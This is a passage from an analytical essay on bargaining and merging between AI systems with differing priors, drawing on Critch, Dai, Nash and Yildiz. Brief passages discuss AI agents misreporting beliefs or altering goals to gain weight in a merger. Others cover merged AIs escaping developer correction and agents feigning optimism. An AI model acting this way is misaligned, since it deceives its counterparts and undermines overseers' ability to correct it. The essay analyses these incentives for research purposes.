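### Consent and the cost of refusing

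An obvious objection to forbidding the bet is that Alice and Bob are adults who own the cake, know each other's beliefs, and have agreed to the terms. A planner who forbids it replaces their judgement with one that neither of them shares. Brunnermeier and colleagues accept that their criterion is paternalistic, but they want planners to apply it only to disagreements within a group, not to one person's odd investments.

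Consent may well be a good reason to let the bet go ahead, but it doesn't show that both parties gain. Mongin similarly distinguishes the democratic idea that a society should carry out what its citizens unanimously decide from the claim that a unanimous preference shows what is good for them, and one can accept the idea while rejecting the claim.

Accepting the bet out of respect for Bob's judgement also looks less generous from Alice's side. By her own beliefs, the bet raises her expected utility by 7 and lowers Bob's by 17, from 20 to 3. Bob expects the same gain for himself and the same loss for her. Either would refuse the bet if they trusted their own beliefs and cared about the other's utility even half as much as their own.

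Consent is a weaker defence of a bet when the people who consent aren't the ones who would lose. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler are most worried about institutions, such as pension funds, that bet with other people's money. A government that bets its citizens' share of a powerful AI system is in much the same position, and so is an AI agent that bets on a company's behalf.

Critch doesn't think people should build machines that follow his recursion just because it is Pareto-optimal. He told Filan in 2020 that he meant the result to describe what a Pareto-optimal machine must do, and that the process can lead to many bad outcomes. The worst use of the paper he could think of was for someone to simply run the formula. People would sign up because the terms looked great given their own beliefs, and those with mistaken beliefs would get badly hurt.

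Critch still cares about Pareto optimality because it makes people more likely to cooperate. Everyone has some alternative to a joint plan, and a plan that misses a chance to please someone may needlessly be worth less to that person than their alternative. Suppose Alice's and Bob's alternatives are independent, and each is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 30 to its owner. The chance that both accept is 44% for an even split and 81% for the cake bet. That difference matters a lot if failing to agree means that two countries fight over AI technology, as Critch fears.

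But Alice and Bob should already have counted the harm failure would do them when they valued their alternatives. If each really could get 22 alone, they would have 44 between them without a deal and only 30 with the bet, so failing to agree would leave them better off. The argument for betting therefore works only if failure would harm other people, or if the parties' alternatives are worse than they think.

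The second possibility is quite realistic. Suppose that without a deal Alice and Bob will race for a prize worth 30, and racing will cost each of them 5. If each sees a 90% chance of winning, each values the race at 22 and rejects an even split. The race is a duel, with a total value of 20 under any single belief. Both would prefer the cake bet, which has a total value of 30. The bet even passes the no-betting criterion when the alternative is the race, because if each has an even chance of winning the race and the cake is equally likely to be red or green, the bet is worth 15 to each and the race only 10. An agreement based on conflicting beliefs can therefore be worth having if it replaces a conflict based on the same kind of mistake.

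Critch sees a trade-off between cooperation and fairness to those whose beliefs turn out to be wrong. He suggests adding fairness as a constraint but has no formula for the right balance. One simple constraint would limit the stakes. If a new cake arrives every day, the robot could split every second one and allocate the rest by bet. Alice and Bob would each expect 23.5 per cake, still enough to keep them from racing, and even someone who lost every bet would average 10.

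### Sharing information first

Critch also told Filan that a joint policy should treat beliefs and preferences differently. It should generally leave people's preferences alone, but people can improve their beliefs by sharing what they know. His paper contains little about this, and he hoped others would design ways for the institutions that control powerful AI systems to share information.

This helps most when one party knows something the other doesn't. If Bob gives red a probability of 0.1 only because he hasn't seen the bakery's order book, Alice can show it to him, and he will drop the bet. But her expected utility then falls from 27 to 20, so she has a good reason to keep the book to herself unless she gets something in return, such as more initial weight. Sharing can also take a lot of effort, and Filan noted that some knowledge, such as a lifetime's experience of talking to people,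 is hard to put into words.

If Alice and Bob share all the information they can and still want to bet, neither is exploiting a secret, which makes their consent more meaningful. But their beliefs still can't both be right, and the total is still 30 instead of 40. Whether they should bet depends mostly on what they would do without a deal. If they would otherwise split the cake, they should probably split it.

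## Merging two AI systems with different priors

Unlike Alice and Bob, who share a robot but remain separate people, two AI systems could merge, replacing themselves with a single successor that serves the goals of both. If their priors differ, they have to decide what the successor will believe. If it takes the average of their beliefs, which is the obvious choice, both systems can have a reason to refuse the merger.

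### Why AI systems might merge

Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these costs but increases agency costs, because the people who run the merged company have their own interests and someone has to monitor them.

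Dai, a computer engineer, thought that two AI systems could escape this drawback by building a third that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, then giving it all their information and assets. They would have to check the new AI only while building it, which Dai thought much easier than finding out what source code an existing AI is running. If this is right, a whole society of AIs might merge into one. AIs that can't merge could instead rewrite themselves to pursue a common goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to check that they all had. But that process might stop when two groups were left, because there would be no third party to check them.

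In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai argued that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. Dai was responding to Robin Hanson's suggestion that people could live comfortably among far more capable robots, as long as the robots kept the peace with the same laws that protected people's property. Dai also argued that merging may give AIs a large competitive advantage, so a method for making AI safe could fail in practice if it leaves the AI unable to merge.

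All this assumes the AIs can agree on what to build. According to a note at the end of the 2008 post, the new AI would average the original AIs' priors as well as their utility functions. Less than two months later, Dai found a case in which this doesn't work.

### The safe

In Dai's *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock. They can try to open it the next day for $1 per attempt. Each values the contents at 3 utils (units of utility) and the best other use of $1 at 2 utils. Each is 90% sure it has guessed the combination, but their guesses differ because they have different priors. Call the AIs X and Y, and suppose X's guess is 1234 and Y's is 5678.

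If X and Y stay separate, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying its own guess, which is better than the 2 it expects from spending the money on something else. A successor with the average of their priors would give each guess a probability of 0.45. It would expect only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 from an attempt, so it would spend the money on something else. X and Y can both foresee this, so they refuse to merge.

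The figure of 0.45 assumes that each AI gives the other's guess no chance of being right. This assumption hardly matters, because even if each gave its remaining 10% to the other's guess, the average would be 0.5 and an attempt would be worth 1.5. Who gets the contents matters more. The example works if whoever opens the safe keeps what is inside. If both AIs could make full use of the contents, as they could with a scientific discovery, the contents would be worth 6 to the pair. A successor that added up their utilities would then value an attempt at 0.45 × 6 = 2.7 and would go ahead.

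X and Y could also avoid the problem by waiting a day or by leaving two dollars out of the merger. But AIs with different priors will probably disagree about many other things, and they can't list them all in advance.

Dai's other example involves different goals instead of different priors. One AI gets 1 util if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips, and the other gets 1 util if at least 60% becomes staples. A successor that added up their utilities would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, however small the difference, so the AI with the less promising goal would refuse to merge. They could instead toss a coin to choose the successor's goal before building it. If both goals are almost certain to succeed when unopposed, each AI then has nearly a 50% chance of achieving its goal.

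A coin toss for complete control doesn't solve the problem of the safe. If X won, it would spend one dollar on 1234 and the other elsewhere, for an expected 2.7 + 2 = 4.7. X has an even chance of winning, so the toss is worth 2.35 to it, which is less than the 2.7 it expects on its own.

### A successor that keeps both sets of beliefs

Dai concluded that two rational AIs might refuse to merge into a rational AI but agree to merge into an "irrational" one. Dai suggested that standard decision theory describes how individuals decide, and that AIs that represent groups may need a broader theory.

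Critch's recursion, published nine years later, is one candidate. It evaluates each AI's prospects by that AI's own beliefs. With equal weights, the successor scores spending both dollars elsewhere at 2 + 2 = 4. Trying both combinations, and giving the contents to the AI whose guess works, scores 2.7 + 2.7 = 5.4. So the successor tries both combinations, and X and Y no longer have a reason to refuse.

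That policy only matches what X and Y each expect without merging, but the successor can do better by trying one guess at a time. Suppose it tries 1234 first. If the safe opens, X gets the contents and the dollar the successor no longer needs, worth 5 in total. If it doesn't, the successor tries 5678 for Y. X now expects 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and Y still expects 2.7 because it was sure that 1234 would fail. If they toss a coin to decide whose guess goes first, each expects 3.6 before the toss.

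This gain comes from a bet on whose guess is right. Under the averaged beliefs, the policy is worth 3.6 to X and Y together, less than the 4 they would get by ignoring the safe. Someone who doesn't count gains that rest on incompatible beliefs could say the successor with averaged beliefs was right to leave the safe alone.

### Treating probability as caring

One can describe the successor that keeps both sets of beliefs as an ordinary agent with a single prior and a single utility function, by rewriting the difference in priors as a difference in how much each AI values outcomes in each state. Without this rewriting, the successor looks irrational because it has no single opinion about the combination.

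Let p(s) be the probability an agent gives to state s, and u(s) its utility if it follows some plan and s is the true state. Let q be any other prior. Then

p(s) × u(s) = q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × u(s)

Summing this over all states shows that an agent with prior p and utility u ranks every plan the same way as an agent with prior q whose utility in each state s is u multiplied by p(s)/q(s).

The identity requires q to give a positive probability to every state to which p does. X's prior therefore can't serve as the shared one, because X gives no chance to 5678 working and Y gives it 90%. The average of the two priors always meets the requirement. For the safe, it gives these numbers:

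| | 1234 works | 5678 works | Neither works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged prior | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Multiplier for X's utility | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Multiplier for Y's utility | 0 | 2 | 1 |

If 1234 works, the contents now count as 6 for X instead of 3, so an attempt is worth 0.45 × 6 = 2.7, as it was under X's own beliefs. A dollar spent elsewhere is still worth 2 to X on average. A successor that uses the averaged prior and adds up the rewritten utilities therefore tries the combinations. The successor in Dai's example failed because it averaged the priors without rewriting the utilities.

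The weights on the two AIs can then stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem, because the multipliers replace Critch's moving weights. With a shared prior of 50% for a red cake, a whole red cake is worth 54 if Alice gets it and 6 if Bob does, and a whole green cake is worth 6 if Alice gets it and 54 if Bob does. Splitting either cake is worth 40 in total, so a robot with equal, fixed weights gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob.

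Rewriting the priors this way doesn't change anyone's choices, before or after new evidence. After an observation, it multiplies all of X's expected utilities by the same positive number, so X ranks its options as before. The shared prior also carries no information about the world, since a shared prior of 99% for a red cake would lead to the same decisions with different multipliers. Alice and Bob would still give different forecasts, and one of them would still go without cake. X and Y have to know each other's original priors to calculate the multipliers.

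One can treat the identity as bookkeeping, but Dai has considered taking it more literally. Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009) compares four interpretations of probability. On the mainstream interpretation, only one possible world is real, and probabilities are beliefs about which one it is. Dai leaned towards another, on which all possible worlds are real and an agent's probabilities measure how much it cares about each. Dai's reason was that any prior held before all evidence seems arbitrary, and an agent is allowed to have arbitrary values.

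A commenter objected that people could then choose to care about worlds in which everything goes their way. The reply was that hardly anyone has such values. Even someone convinced that all possible worlds are real probably wouldn't spend all their money on lottery tickets.

If Alice's probabilities measure how much she cares, the cake bet is like swapping an apple for a banana, because she gives up cake in worlds that matter less to her. But this depends on the other worlds being real. If only one world is real, a robot that gives Bob the cake there hasn't given Alice anything.

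### Before or after the evidence

X and Y can bet on the combination only before they try the lock. Once 1234 has opened the safe, Y has nothing to offer X for a share of the contents.

Other deals also disappear once the parties know more. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) questions the common view that people should put off lasting agreements until they have learned and reflected much more, because some deals that benefit everyone depend on shared uncertainty. For example, two AIs with equal chances of ending up with nearly all the resources in some region might agree to share them now, but not after one has won them. Like the companies' flood insurance, such a deal works even with a common prior, so it is a less questionable reason to merge early than the bet on the safe.

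Merging early also makes priors matter for longer. Suppose the purchasing agents A and B merge with equal weights, keep both sets of beliefs, and then see five clean audit reports. They now nearly agree about the supplier, but A had assigned those reports almost five times the probability that B had, so A's company keeps almost five times the weight of B's. If they had merged after the reports, they could have negotiated the weights when they hardly disagreed.

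The relevant evidence can also come from thinking. In Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012), a powerful being has calculated the millionth digit of pi. If the digit had been even, an AI that wants only staples would have controlled a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. But the digit is odd, so an AI that wants only paperclips controls a universe that could produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. The staple AI asks the paperclip AI to hand over control. It points out that, before either knew the digit, both would have agreed to swap, because each would far prefer a 50% chance of 10²⁰ of the items it wants to a 50% chance of 10¹⁰.

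One argument against the paperclip AI honouring a deal it never made is that both AIs can work out the digit, unlike the result of a coin toss, and the staple AI has nothing left to trade. But a contributor to the discussion of *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* says it seems right for an AI that can't yet calculate the digit to rewrite itself so that it will keep the bargain.

In a real merger, one AI may have much more computing power than the other. If the faster AI offers to bet on the result of a calculation, the slower one should be suspicious, because the faster AI may already know the answer.

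### Checking the successor and the partners

Dai's case for merging depends on the AIs being able to check the successor as they build it. They could agree on a design, build the successor where both can watch, and transfer their assets to it only after testing it.

Reading a system's design isn't enough, because the system that gets built may not match it. In the 2020 SolarWinds hack, attackers broke into the server that turned the company's source code into finished software and added their own code to its updates. *Attestable builds* (2025), which proposes a way to prove that a program was compiled from a given source, notes that the source code never changed. Only a forensic inspection of the build machines uncovered the attack, after many customers had installed the software.

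Hardware can help here. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page by the research organisation FAR.AI, some modern chips can prove that they are running the expected AI model and that nobody has tampered with the code. X and Y would still have to trust the companies that designed and made the chips. And if the successor is a neural network, knowing which network is running doesn't reveal what goals it will pursue.

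X and Y also need to check each other's reports, because even a perfectly built successor will serve whatever goals and beliefs they reported. Critch warns that Alice might exaggerate how well she could do without a deal to get more initial weight. An AI's actions reveal only limited information about its beliefs. If Y sees X pay a dollar to try 1234, Y learns that X gives the guess a probability of at least 2/3, since 2/3 × 3 = 2, but Y needs the exact probability to work out the multipliers.

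Inspecting X's code might reveal more, but it could also give X an incentive to change its goals beforehand. If a more demanding goal would get X a larger share, X could adopt it and would really have that goal when inspected. The AIs could remove this incentive by basing the deal on the goals and beliefs they had at some earlier date, if they have training records that both trust.

### When the loser wants to leave

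If X and Y hand over everything they own to a successor and shut down, neither can back out after losing a bet, as it might under an ordinary contract. The successor also has no reason to reopen the deal, because its original policy remains best by its own standards whatever it observes.

But the companies or governments that X and Y acted for still exist. The one whose AI lost could go to court, cut the power to a data centre or build a new AI. If it can gain from this, the other should expect it from the start.

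The parties can bet less when the loser has a better alternative to the deal. Suppose that Alice or Bob could leave after seeing the cake's colour and get a utility of 5 elsewhere. The robot must then give the loser at least that much. If utility rises linearly between no cake and half a cake, and again between half and a whole, an eighth of the cake is worth 5 and the remaining seven eighths are worth 27.5. Each now expects (0.9 × 27.5) + (0.1 × 5) = 25.25, instead of 27 from the full bet. If the loser could get 20 by leaving, the robot would have to split every cake equally.

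If there were a new cake every day, the robot could follow the usual policy until the loser was about to leave, and then raise the loser's weight just enough to prevent it. Alternatively, the parties could put their assets where neither can take them back. That would allow larger bets but make it harder for people to step in if the successor turned out to have a serious flaw.

### AIs that people can correct

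Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets its creator change its preferences. According to *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* (2026), they thought of this as desirable, because developers may get an AI's preferences wrong the first time, but unnatural, because a rational agent should expect its present goals to be met less well if someone replaces them.

Dai argued in 2019 that a corrigible AI seemingly couldn't merge with one that wasn't corrigible, or that was corrigible in a different way. Suppose X's developer can correct X, but nobody can correct Y. If the developer can also correct the merged AI, it could remove Y's goals, so Y won't agree to merge. If the developer can't correct the merged AI, it loses control of everything X owned.

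If both AIs have developers who can correct them, one solution is to let either developer pause the successor but require both to approve any change to its goals. But a developer whose side had lost a bet could then demand better terms by threatening to pause the successor. Requiring both to approve a pause would prevent this but would let one developer keep a dangerous system running. This solution also doesn't apply if one of the AIs has no human overseer.

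A corrigible AI could still trade. It would lose only the extra benefit of merging, which may be small if the AIs can't easily check each other's goals and beliefs. In that case, AIs would still need contracts and some way to enforce them, so Hanson's hope that their laws might protect people too would be more reasonable than Dai suggested.

### AIs without a utility function

Another objection to Dai's proposal is that real AIs may have no explicit utility function to average. A neural network's goals, if it has any, may be spread throughout the network and mixed up with its beliefs.

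Merging X and Y may not require separating their beliefs from their values. Suppose each can score a complete plan for the successor, covering what the successor would do after every possible observation. If each system's scores reflect both how likely it thinks each result is and how much it wants that result, then choosing the plan with the highest weighted sum of scores gives a Pareto-optimal policy.

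But X and Y have to score whole plans in advance. If the successor asked them for new scores after each observation and kept the weights fixed, it would have the same problem as the robot that can't give a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob. Real plans are also too long to write out in full, and a network's scores may be inconsistent, or unreliable in situations unlike those it was trained on.

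AIs with simple, explicit goals would find merging easier, which could put pressure on other AIs to simplify theirs. An AI that serves people with complicated and partly unsettled values might replace those values with a simpler goal so that it could join a powerful coalition. It might do so before those people had worked out what they wanted.

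## How different expectations delay or help a bargain

Two AI systems must agree on terms before they can merge, share a machine or sign a contract. The terms each will accept depend on the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if negotiation fails.

Suppose A's company claims $100,000 from the supplier for a faulty batch of parts, and A negotiates with the supplier's sales agent. If they don't settle, a court will award the company everything or nothing, and each side will spend $10,000 on the case. If both agents think the company has a 50% chance of winning, the company expects to gain $40,000 from going to court and the supplier expects to lose $60,000. Both would prefer any settlement between those figures.

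John Nash proposed a way to choose a settlement in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He listed conditions that a reasonable solution should meet, such as Pareto optimality and equal treatment of parties in identical positions, and proved that only maximising the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point meets them all. For a settlement of s thousand dollars, the product here is (s − 40)(60 − s), which is largest when s is 50. Rescaling one party's utility doesn't change the outcome, so the rule avoids the problem that made equal weights arbitrary for Alice and Bob. If neither would get anything without the robot, the rule selects the policy that gives each an expected 27.

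When priors differ, each side uses its own beliefs to calculate its payoff at the disagreement point. Yildiz (2010) describes what can then happen in *Bargaining with Optimism*. If A gives its company a 60% chance of winning and the sales agent still says 50%, A won't accept less than $50,000, and Nash's rule gives $55,000, so A's optimism earns its company an extra $5,000. But if A says 80%, it holds out for at least $70,000 while the supplier will pay at most $60,000, so they go to court. This happens whenever the gap between their probabilities is larger than the total legal costs divided by the claim, which is 20 percentage points here. Whatever the court awards, both sides would have done better to settle for that amount and save the legal costs.

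Each company therefore has some reason to want an optimistic agent. If A estimates 60% and the sales agent estimates 40%, they can settle only at exactly $50,000, and any more optimism on either side sends them to court.

The court's rules also affect whether the agents settle. Suppose A is sure that the judge will find the supplier 60% to blame, and the sales agent is sure that the judge will say 40%. If the judge awards everything to whichever side is less to blame, each agent is certain of winning. If the award is in proportion to blame, they expect awards of $60,000 and $40,000, and can just barely settle. Yildiz reports that the economist James Andreoni and the legal scholar Ray Madoff found, in theory and in experiments, that winner-take-all rules make settlement less likely. Companies that expect their agents to disagree could agree on proportional awards in advance.

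### When both sides expect the last word

Parties often disagree about how strong their positions will be later in the same negotiation. *Bargaining Without a Common Prior* (Yildiz, 2003) studies two parties dividing a pie worth 1. In each period, something outside their control, such as a mediator, picks one of them to propose a division. If the other refuses, the pie shrinks and they try again. Each party has its own prior about who will be picked, and these priors are common knowledge. Being picked is the only source of bargaining power in the basic model, but it can stand for other sources, such as the support of a powerful third party.

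Suppose two parties are dividing a pie worth 1 in the first period, 0.9 in the second and nothing afterwards. Whoever makes the last offer can demand everything, because the other party gets nothing by refusing. If each party thinks it has a 0.8 chance of making that offer, each expects 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 from waiting. They can't both get 0.72 in the first period, so they wait. One of them then gets 0.9 and the other gets nothing. If each thinks its chance is 0.5, each expects only 0.45 from waiting, so they settle in the first period.

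It seems to follow that parties who stay optimistic for longer will wait longer. Yildiz proved that the opposite can happen. Keep the probability at 0.8 and let the pie lose a tenth of its value every period:

| Periods until the deadline | What each expects from waiting for it | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.720 | 1.440 |
| 2 | 0.648 | 1.296 |
| 3 | 0.583 | 1.166 |
| 4 | 0.525 | 1.050 |
| 5 | 0.472 | 0.945 |

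With four periods to go, the two bargainers still wait, though both know that 34% of the pie will disappear. With five, they settle because waiting would shrink the pie too much.

Now suppose there are six periods to go. If they refuse to settle, each hoping to be picked in the next period, whoever proposes then has to offer the other 0.472 and can keep only 0.528. Being picked is therefore worth just 0.055, compared with the whole pie at the deadline. Each expects about 0.517 in the next period, which is worth 0.465 now. Together these shares come to 0.93, less than the whole pie, so they settle at once. The same reasoning applies with seven or seventy periods to go. Being picked is worth so little because each party's optimism makes it hold out for a large share, which leaves little for the other to gain by proposing.

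The theorem doesn't cover optimism about getting a better deal elsewhere. A party doesn't need the other's consent to take such a deal, so the other's stubbornness doesn't lower its hopes. Ali (2006) found that delay can also return when there are three or more parties. If the probabilities they each give themselves of being picked to make an offer add up to more than about 2, they alternate between periods in which they would settle and periods in which they would wait, however distant the deadline. These delays become very short when offers are frequent, as they could be between AI agents.

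Simsek and Yildiz's *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining* (2014) shows that when a deadline is near, optimism about future bargaining power makes parties wait until just before it to agree, and that an approaching election can have a similar effect. In the model, the deadline effect is weaker if the parties are less sure when the deadline will come. A company that wants its AI agents to settle early might therefore avoid setting a final round that both sides can foresee.

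### Waiting to be proved right

In the 2003 model, the parties don't change their minds about who will be picked. Yildiz (2004), in *Waiting to Persuade*, lets them learn. A party that thinks it has the stronger position expects events to convince the other side to accept its terms. The other side expects the reverse, just as A and B each expect their second audit report to persuade the other.

Suppose each party starts as if it had already seen ten picks of who makes the offer and had won eight of them. Each gives itself a 0.8 chance of being picked next, and both update on every pick they see. There is no deadline, and the pie loses 1% of its value each period. By Yildiz's formulas, they settle after eleven periods, when the pie has lost about 10% of its value. This date doesn't depend on who is picked in the meantime, so both know it from the start. They still can't agree sooner, because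 they don't know what the terms will be and each expects them to be favourable to itself.

They are still optimistic when they settle, since their probabilities of being picked next add up to 1.29. They settle because each new pick changes a party's beliefs less than the last one did, and eventually a party would lose more from the shrinking pie than it would gain by waiting for the other side to change its mind. They would settle immediately if the pie lost 10% per period instead of 1%. They would also settle immediately if each started as if it had won 80 picks out of 100. Both would then stay optimistic for longer, but waiting would do little to change the other's mind.

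In these models, an agent with firm, optimistic beliefs does well if the other side knows about them, so AI developers have an incentive to build agents that pretend to have such beliefs. Yildiz expects that when beliefs are private, parties will try to build a reputation for optimism, which can itself cause delay.

Some evidence from real disputes fits the learning model. Yildiz reports a study by Yasutora Watanabe of malpractice cases in Florida from 1985 to 1999. Watanabe estimated that, on average, plaintiffs initially put their chance of winning at 96% and defendants put it at 30%, while the true chance was about 50%. The estimated model predicts an average of 6.6 quarters between filing and settlement, compared with 7.4 in the data. But Watanabe inferred these beliefs by fitting a model in which optimism and learning cause the delay, rather than by asking the parties what they believed.

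Evidence from labour disputes also counts against optimism as a general explanation. In some of these disputes, an arbitrator must choose one side's final offer and can't impose a compromise. Optimism should make settlement harder under this rule, as it does with winner-take-all courts. But settlements are more common under it than under ordinary arbitration, and Henry Farber and Max Bazerman concluded in 1989 that optimism alone can't explain the difference.

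### A mock lawsuit

Experimenters can ask people what they expect and control what they have seen. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, assigned 98 business students to opposing sides of a case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Both sides read the same 27 pages and knew that the other had too. A judge who had seen the same material had already decided on an award, which would apply if they failed to settle. Before negotiating, the students guessed the award and earned a reward if they came close.

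Each pair then had 30 minutes to settle, and every five minutes without a settlement cost each side $5,000 in imaginary legal fees. The final amounts affected the students' grades. The plaintiff's guess was higher than the defendant's by an average of $6,562 in the pairs that settled and $41,800 in the pairs that didn't.

This correlation doesn't show that the difference in guesses caused the failures, since stubborn people might both guess selfishly and refuse to compromise. Babcock and colleagues therefore asked half of the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing:

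| | Ordinary instructions | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Average gap between guesses | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that settled | 65% | 96% |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

In earlier work, merely telling people about the bias didn't help. People expected their opponents to have it but thought they were immune themselves.

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, told some people which side they were on before they read the case, and told others only after they had read it and guessed the award, as Autor (2006) describes in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. Those who knew their side first settled less often. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and found an effect in the same direction, but so much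 smaller that their Bayesian analysis favoured the hypothesis of no effect. They still considered the replication successful, partly because self-serving judgements about the legal arguments accounted for the whole difference in settlement rates.

Optimism may also matter more when there is less to divide. In *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?*, Colzani and Santos-Pinto (2021) made some people overconfident by giving them an easy quiz. Each pair then bargained over a sum that was larger if the two had done well compared with the others. Bargaining failed in 15% of pairs after the easy quiz and 4% after a hard one. After the easy quiz, 28% of pairs with the small sum failed to reach a deal, while every pair with the large sum reached one.

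The students in the mock lawsuit had the same evidence, so a difference in evidence can't explain their different guesses. But they aren't good examples of reasonable agents with different priors either, because the experimenters assigned their roles at random, independently of what the judge decided. Under Hanson's pre-rationality condition, a student who understood that their role had caused their optimism could not keep it, just as A and B could not keep a difference that came from a random seed.

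Developers could test AI negotiators for the same bias more easily than a law firm can test its lawyers. Before a negotiation, a company could ask two copies of its model to predict the court's award, telling only one of them which side it will represent. If that copy is more optimistic, the company should probably negotiate on the other copy's estimate. If two companies use different models, even their neutral copies might disagree, and asking each model to list the weaknesses in its side's case wouldn't necessarily remove that difference.

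### Can different priors explain war?

The lawsuit has the same structure as a puzzle about war. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, and fighting would cost each 10. If each has an even chance of winning, each expects 40 from a war, and both would be better off splitting the territory evenly. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments would miss such a deal. His main answers were that each side has private information and reasons to misrepresent it, and that they can't always commit to keeping an agreement.

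If each side gave itself a 70% chance of winning, each would expect 60 from a war, and no division could give both that much. But Fearon accepted that rational leaders with the same information should reach the same conclusion, so on his account such optimism must come from private information or a failure of rationality.

Alastair Smith and Allan Stam dropped the common prior assumption in *Bargaining and the Nature of War* (2004). In their model, countries have different priors about how likely each is to win a battle. Each battle gives them evidence, and they can make peace once their beliefs are close enough. This also helps to explain why wars end before one side has lost everything. The process is much like the one in *Waiting to Persuade*, except that the parties learn by fighting.

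Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay defended the common prior in a 2006 reply to Smith and Stam. In *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), they argued that with a common prior, mutual optimism can't cause war even if each side has private information. They assumed that either side can avoid war by choosing to negotiate, so war, like a bet, needs both sides' consent. Each government should then ask why the other is willing to fight, and the argument against betting applies.

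Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar objected in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationale for War* (2011) that this result depends on letting either side secure a peaceful settlement by itself. In the usual models, one country makes a demand and the other must accept it or fight. Suppose they dispute something worth 100, and war would cost each of them 10. The country making the demand has an 80% chance of winning if its opponent is weak and 30% if it is strong. It considers these equally likely, while the opponent knows which is true. A weak opponent would give up 90 to avoid war, and a strong one only 40. Demanding 40 therefore guarantees peace. Demanding 90 brings 90 from a weak opponent and a war worth 30 − 10 = 20 against a strong one, for an average of 55. So the country demands 90, which leads to war half the time. In those cases, the country put its own chance of winning at 55% when it made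 the demand, and its opponent put its own at 70%, although they have a common prior.

Slantchev and Tarar seem right that optimism can lead to war even with a common prior, but their example doesn't make Smith and Stam's model redundant. In Slantchev and Tarar's example, the first country would lower its demand if a strong opponent could prove its strength. Two countries with different priors, as in Smith and Stam's model, might examine each other's armies thoroughly and still disagree. Whether real governments have such priors is an empirical question that we can't answer from these models. The distinction affects which tools are worth building for AI systems, because tools that let them verify each other's information would address Slantchev and Tarar's problem but not necessarily Smith and Stam's.

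### Contracts that leave the question open

Disagreement prevented a settlement in the lawsuit but gave A and B a reason to trade tickets. Whether it hinders or helps a bargain depends on whether the terms can vary with the disputed event. To reach a fixed settlement, A and the sales agent must agree on a single price for the verdict. They can keep their different opinions if they sign a contingent contract, in which payments depend on what happens.

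Suppose again that A gives its company an 80% chance of winning in court and the sales agent gives it 50%. The two sides each pay $1,000 for an independent inspector and agree that the supplier will pay $100,000 if the inspector finds the parts faulty and nothing if not. If both expect the inspector to reach the conclusion a court would, A's company expects to gain $79,000 instead of $70,000, and the supplier expects to lose $51,000 instead of $60,000. Each side saves $9,000 whoever is right, so this gain doesn't depend on their beliefs being incompatible.

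Parties who go to trial sometimes agree to limit the stakes. Under a high-low agreement, the defendant pays a fixed high amount if it loses and a fixed low amount if it wins. Yildiz reports a result by J.J. Prescott, Kathryn Spier and Albert Yoon that such agreements can be optimal for parties who are optimistic but dislike risk. The parties can still bet on the verdict, but they also have to pay for the trial.

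Disagreement can produce a deal where there would otherwise be none. Suppose B's company values an order at $980, the supplier needs at least $1,000 for it, and neither figure depends on when the order arrives. They then add the earlier $100 late-delivery clause. B values the clause at $69 and the sales agent expects it to cost $20, so any price between $1,020 and $1,049 suits both. But the order costs $20 more than it is worth, so together the companies are $20 worse off. A company that reviews its agent's contracts should check whether each deal would make sense without the clause.

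The two optimists dividing a pie could also use a contingent contract. Suppose the pie shrinks because work stops until they agree. They could sign today, restart the work, and give the whole pie to whichever of them the mediator picks tomorrow. Each would expect 0.8 instead of 0.72, because the pie would no longer shrink. In work on bargaining over risky assets, Yildiz shows that immediate agreement is always a possible equilibrium if the parties can always reach every Pareto-optimal allocation.

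This works only if the mediator still picks someone after the negotiation is over and both parties accept the result. Real bargaining power is usually harder to observe. It may depend on which company can hold out longer, what other offers will arrive, or whether a threat is believable, and once the parties have signed, nobody finds out who would have given in first.

The parties may be able to tie the terms to a measurable substitute for future bargaining power. If A and a supplier disagree about next year's bargaining power because they disagree about whether parts will be scarce, they can tie the price to a published index. Two countries that each expect to win a race to build powerful AI could make their shares of a joint project depend on how their current systems score on agreed tests. But each country would then have a reason to train its system for the tests, and might not think the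 scores predict who would win.

AI negotiators could make some of these contracts easier to arrange by searching for events that both sides can observe and drafting terms for each outcome. They could also split a large disagreement into smaller ones, for example by setting a separate payment for each monthly delivery. Experiments are needed to find out how far language models actually do this. The negotiators' principals would still need a court, an escrow account or some other way to make the losing side pay.

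## Threats and mistaken beliefs about the other agent's beliefs

The optimists who waited too long to divide their pie knew each other's priors, but an agent can also be wrong about what the other agent believes. If one of them makes a threat, this mistake can lead to the worst outcome for both.

Suppose the supplier's sales agent tells B that deliveries will stop unless B's company pays a surcharge of $2 million. If deliveries stop, B's company will lose $10 million and the supplier will lose $5 million. The sales agent may have committed itself to the threat, for instance by installing a program that halts deliveries unless the money arrives. Or it may be bluffing, in which case B can refuse at no cost.

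Let p be the probability B gives to the sales agent being committed. Refusing costs B's company $10p million on average and giving in costs $2 million, so B should give in if

p > 2/10 = 0.2
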